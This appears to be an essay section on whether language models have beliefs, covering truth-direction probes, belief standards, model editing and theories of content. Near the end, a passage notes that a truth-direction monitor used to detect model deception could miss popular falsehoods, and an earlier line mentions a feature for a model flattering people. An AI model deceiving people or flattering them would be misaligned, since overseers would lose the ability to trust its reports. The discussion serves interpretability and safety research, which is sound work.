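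Chalmers takes a possible format for the log's entries from Lewis, who in 1974 imagined interpreting a man called Karl from a complete physical description of him. Each entry records that Karl believes or desires, to some degree, the proposition that a certain sentence expresses in "our/Karl's language". Chalmers prefers our language because we might have to translate entries in another language before we could use them. He allows that some propositions may need new notation. Someone who accepts the translation claim would see the log as a list of translations, whereas Lewis would say that the sentences only pick out propositions. Either way, the log would be useless to a reader who didn't understand the sentences.

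Existing methods are far from producing such a log. Suppose a network reads that Greg lives in Italy and Maria lives in France. A list of its active concepts would be the same if they had swapped countries. In 2024, Feng and colleagues addressed this by training one probe to find names, another to find countries, and a third to detect which name the network had bound to which country. Researchers can combine the probes' outputs to recover that Greg lives in Italy, but only because the probes were built for names and countries.

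Changing a network's answer to a question doesn't show that it has a new belief. In 2022, Meng and colleagues edited a language model so that it placed the Eiffel Tower in Rome. The edited model also advised people who wanted to see the tower to fly to Rome, but it did not complete "Rome has a tower called" with "the Eiffel Tower". A person who had come to believe that the tower was in Rome would normally do both.

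### Standards for belief

Herrmann and Levinstein (2024), in *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*, set out what else a belief would require. They look for an internal mark that a language model puts on statements it takes to be true and then uses in deciding what to write. They propose four standards, each of which a network can meet to a greater or lesser degree:

- **Accuracy.** On questions whose answers the network ought to know, the statements it marks as true should mostly be true.
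- **Coherence.** The marks should respect logic and survive rewording. A network that marks a statement as true should mark its negation as false.
- **Uniformity.** The same way of reading the marks should work for different subjects, such as cities and numbers.
- **Use.** The marks should affect what the network writes in the way that beliefs would.

Accuracy plays the same role here as charity did for Davidson. Herrmann and Levinstein considered requiring reasonable beliefs instead, much as Grandy did, but they thought reasonableness was too hard to test. It is hard to say which false beliefs would be reasonable for a model trained on most of the good text on the internet.

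Testing whether a network uses a representation is harder for beliefs than for grammar. If we change a representation of "people" from plural to singular, the network should predict "is" rather than "are". But a belief's effects depend on the network's other states, and true beliefs would help a network trying to deceive as well as one trying to be honest. Herrmann and Levinstein suggest giving the network a simple problem, such as whether to take an umbrella, a newspaper or an apple out into the rain. If we shift its representation of "umbrellas help keep people dry" towards false, it should start to recommend the newspaper.

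Herrmann and Levinstein describe uniformity as a pragmatic requirement. They think that if researchers couldn't predict where to look for each new statement, it wouldn't be useful to say that the network had a representation of truth, even if the network as a whole tracked the truth. They add that better methods could reveal a uniformity that today's simple probes miss. So whether a network meets their standard depends partly on researchers' tools. A critic of the interest-relativity claim could instead ask whether the network's later layers use the marks in the same way for every subject. That would keep the requirement without mentioning anyone's convenience.

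### Correspondence with the world

Structural theories may explain how a language model trained only on text could have beliefs about anything besides text, since relations between its activations can mirror relations between things it has never encountered. In 2021, Abdou and colleagues gave language models prompts containing colour words such as "violet" and "olive". Words for similar colours tended to produce similar activations, although the match was modest.

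Williams (2025), in *Can structural correspondences ground real world representational content in Large Language Models?*, warns that this doesn't show the models represent colours. The way people use colour words also mirrors the relations between colours, so the models may be exploiting a match with the words instead. Williams therefore requires that later processing be sensitive to the relations between activations, and that the network's success depend on how well those relations match the world.

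Some evidence suggests that networks can meet the first requirement. In 2024, Merullo and colleagues isolated the change that took a model from "Poland" to "Warsaw". When they added it to an activation for China, the model answered "Beijing". The same change worked for many other countries, although it had no effect in 37% of cases.

For the second requirement, we have to decide what counts as success. Williams imagines that Poland moves its capital to Kraków but few people hear about it, and a language model still answers "Warsaw". This is a mistake if the model's task is to name the capital, but not if its task is to predict what people will write. Williams uses the model's training to decide which task it has. Developers first train the model to predict the next token, whether or not the text is true. Later, they usually train it on people's preferences between answers, which depend partly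 on what the answers mean. If this later training rewarded correct answers about capitals, "Warsaw" is now a mistake.

### A direction for truth

Researchers have found directions in language models on which true statements score high and false ones score low. Some of the early ones were not very robust. In 2023, Azaria and Mitchell trained probes that separated true from false statements with high accuracy, but their data included "Penguins can fly" and not "Penguins cannot fly". When Herrmann and Levinstein added negations, accuracy on a set of common facts fell from over 80% to between 40 and 60%, about what guessing would give if half the statements were true. This happened even when they gave the probes some training on other negated sentences.

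Marks and Tegmark found in 2023 that even affirmative and negative statements about cities seemed to have different truth directions. But Garg's retest with Spanish–English translations showed that the successes are not all due to wording.

A direction that accurately classifies affirmative factual statements could be labelled "familiar combination of words" or "widely accepted" instead of "true". The first label could fit because "Paris", "capital" and "France" often occur together in true sentences. Negated sentences are a good test of it, because "Paris is not the capital of France" contains the same words but is false. The second label is harder to rule out, because researchers can measure accuracy only on statements whose truth they are sure of, and most of those are widely accepted. Theories of content differ in how they could separate "true" from these two labels.

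| Theory | "True" or "familiar combination of words"? | "True" or "widely accepted"? |
|---|---|---|
| Causal | Compare the direction's activity on negated statements | Compare unpopular truths with popular falsehoods, but deciding which cases are errors needs a further rule |
| Functional history | Find out which of the two made the direction useful in training | Find out which one training rewarded when they differed |
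| Structural | Check whether statements and their negations lie at opposite ends | Structure alone does not decide |
| Conceptual role | Check whether the network draws different conclusions from a statement and its negation | Check whether the direction guides its own answers or its predictions of what people say |

Causal theories fit the way researchers use probes. *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* (2024) argues that, if representing means carrying information, nothing in principle prevents language models from representing the world. But suppose Poland's capital has moved to Kraków and the direction still scores high on "The capital of Poland is Warsaw". Someone who labels the direction "true" will say that the network has made a mistake, but someone who labels it "widely accepted" won't. The correlation fits both labels. This is the disjunction problem again, and causal theorists need some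 account of normal conditions to solve it.

On a functional-history theory, whether a network has a concept depends on what training reinforced. Herrmann and Levinstein argue that the first stage of training could produce a representation of truth even though it rewards only prediction. Natural selection rewards reproduction, yet it produced animals that track the truth in some matters because doing so helped them reproduce. Similarly, tracking the truth might help a network predict both an encyclopaedia and a lying witness. To show that this had happened, researchers would need examples from training in which truth and popular opinion differed and following the truth improved the predictions. Training on human ratings raises a similar difficulty, because people reward what they believe to be true.

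If a structural theory uses only the fact that each statement lies opposite its negation on a line, it can't determine which end of the line stands for truth. The statements would still be opposite their negations if we exchanged the labels "true" and "false". The rule for "and" does distinguish the ends. A conjunction is true only if both of its parts are true, but with the labels exchanged it would count as true if either part did, which is the rule for "or". Logical relations can therefore show which end stands for truth, but they can't distinguish truth from every other property that respects logic. Herrmann and Levinstein point out that being believed by most people in the West may be a property that respects logic well enough to pass a probe's test.

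On a conceptual role theory, we would look at what the network does with a statement it marks as true. The mark should affect the network's advice if the direction marks what the network itself accepts, and its predictions of what people will say if the direction marks what people generally accept. Suppose the network could write convincingly as someone who had not heard that the capital had moved, and still answer "Kraków" when asked directly. We could then check which of the two behaviors depended on the direction.

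### Whether the mark is a concept

Even if a direction marks exactly the statements that a network accepts, the label "true" may be misleading. Marta's dog may believe that there is a squirrel in the tree without having a concept of truth. A network could likewise mark "Paris is in France" as something to rely on without being able to think about truth. Chalmers makes a similar point about a feature in one of Anthropic's models that researchers labelled "sycophancy". The feature is active when the model flatters people, but a system can be sycophantic without a concept of sycophancy. To show that a network has the concept *true*, researchers would need evidence that it can use the concept in different thoughts, such as the thought that what Greg said is true or that two claims can't both be true.

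If the direction carries the concept *true*, we can translate it with our word "true", though a direction that ignores negation would be a poor match. But if the direction only marks which statements the network accepts, it may not correspond to any word in the sentence we use to give the content. When Marta believes that the rabbit is asleep, we translate the content of her belief as "the rabbit is asleep", and we use "believes" to say what attitude she has to it. Similarly, we would translate the statement the network accepts and treat the mark as evidence of acceptance. Translating the mark as "true" would confuse an attitude with part of its content.

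### Labels with a stated purpose

Suppose one engineer wants to catch wrong answers in a geography quiz that contains only affirmative statements, and another wants to check medical reports full of negations. Each needs to classify at least 75% of statements correctly. A direction that classifies 80% correctly when statements are affirmative and 50% when there are negations is good enough for the quiz but not for the reports. So a label that depends on purposes can still fail a test, because once the engineers have stated the purpose, the range of statements and the required accuracy, whether the label passes depends on the network. They have to state all three before they see the results, because otherwise they could defend almost any label by choosing a purpose that fits it.

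This doesn't yet support the interest-relativity claim, because the engineers can agree about both results. If one engineer called it a truth direction and the other disagreed, a contextualist could say that they were talking about different ranges of statements, as with the hospital's label "fractures". Harding's flexible threshold supports the claim better, since two researchers who agree about every result might still require different amounts of evidence before saying that a network represents something. But this may show only that "represents" is vague, like "tall".

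A network might have a direction that tracks what is widely accepted. In a quiz about well-known facts, this direction would pick out the true answers almost perfectly. On a strongly interest-relative view, an engineer working on the quiz is therefore right to label it "true". On a functional-history theory, the label is wrong, although using it does no harm in the quiz. More questions of this kind wouldn't settle the disagreement, because both sides expect the same results.

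The difference matters more for safety monitoring. Herrmann and Levinstein hope that measuring beliefs will help researchers detect deception, or check whether a model that interviews job candidates recommends people for the reasons it gives. They think such measurements are not sufficient for trustworthy AI and not always necessary. A monitor would be most valuable on questions that people can't answer for themselves, but if it relied on a direction for popular opinion, it could miss a falsehood that most people believe or flag an unpopular truth. Even a perfect truth direction would reveal only what the network believes, and Chalmers points out that safety researchers also need to know its goals.

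None of this requires a network to have a mind. Chalmers suggests speaking of "generalized" attitudes. In this sense, even a thermostat represents that the temperature is 60 degrees and has the goal of making it 70. Whether an AI system has genuine beliefs and desires is a separate question, and Chalmers thinks interpretability research could help answer it. Finding out whether a system is conscious would be harder, because researchers would also need a theory of how physical or computational states give rise to consciousness.
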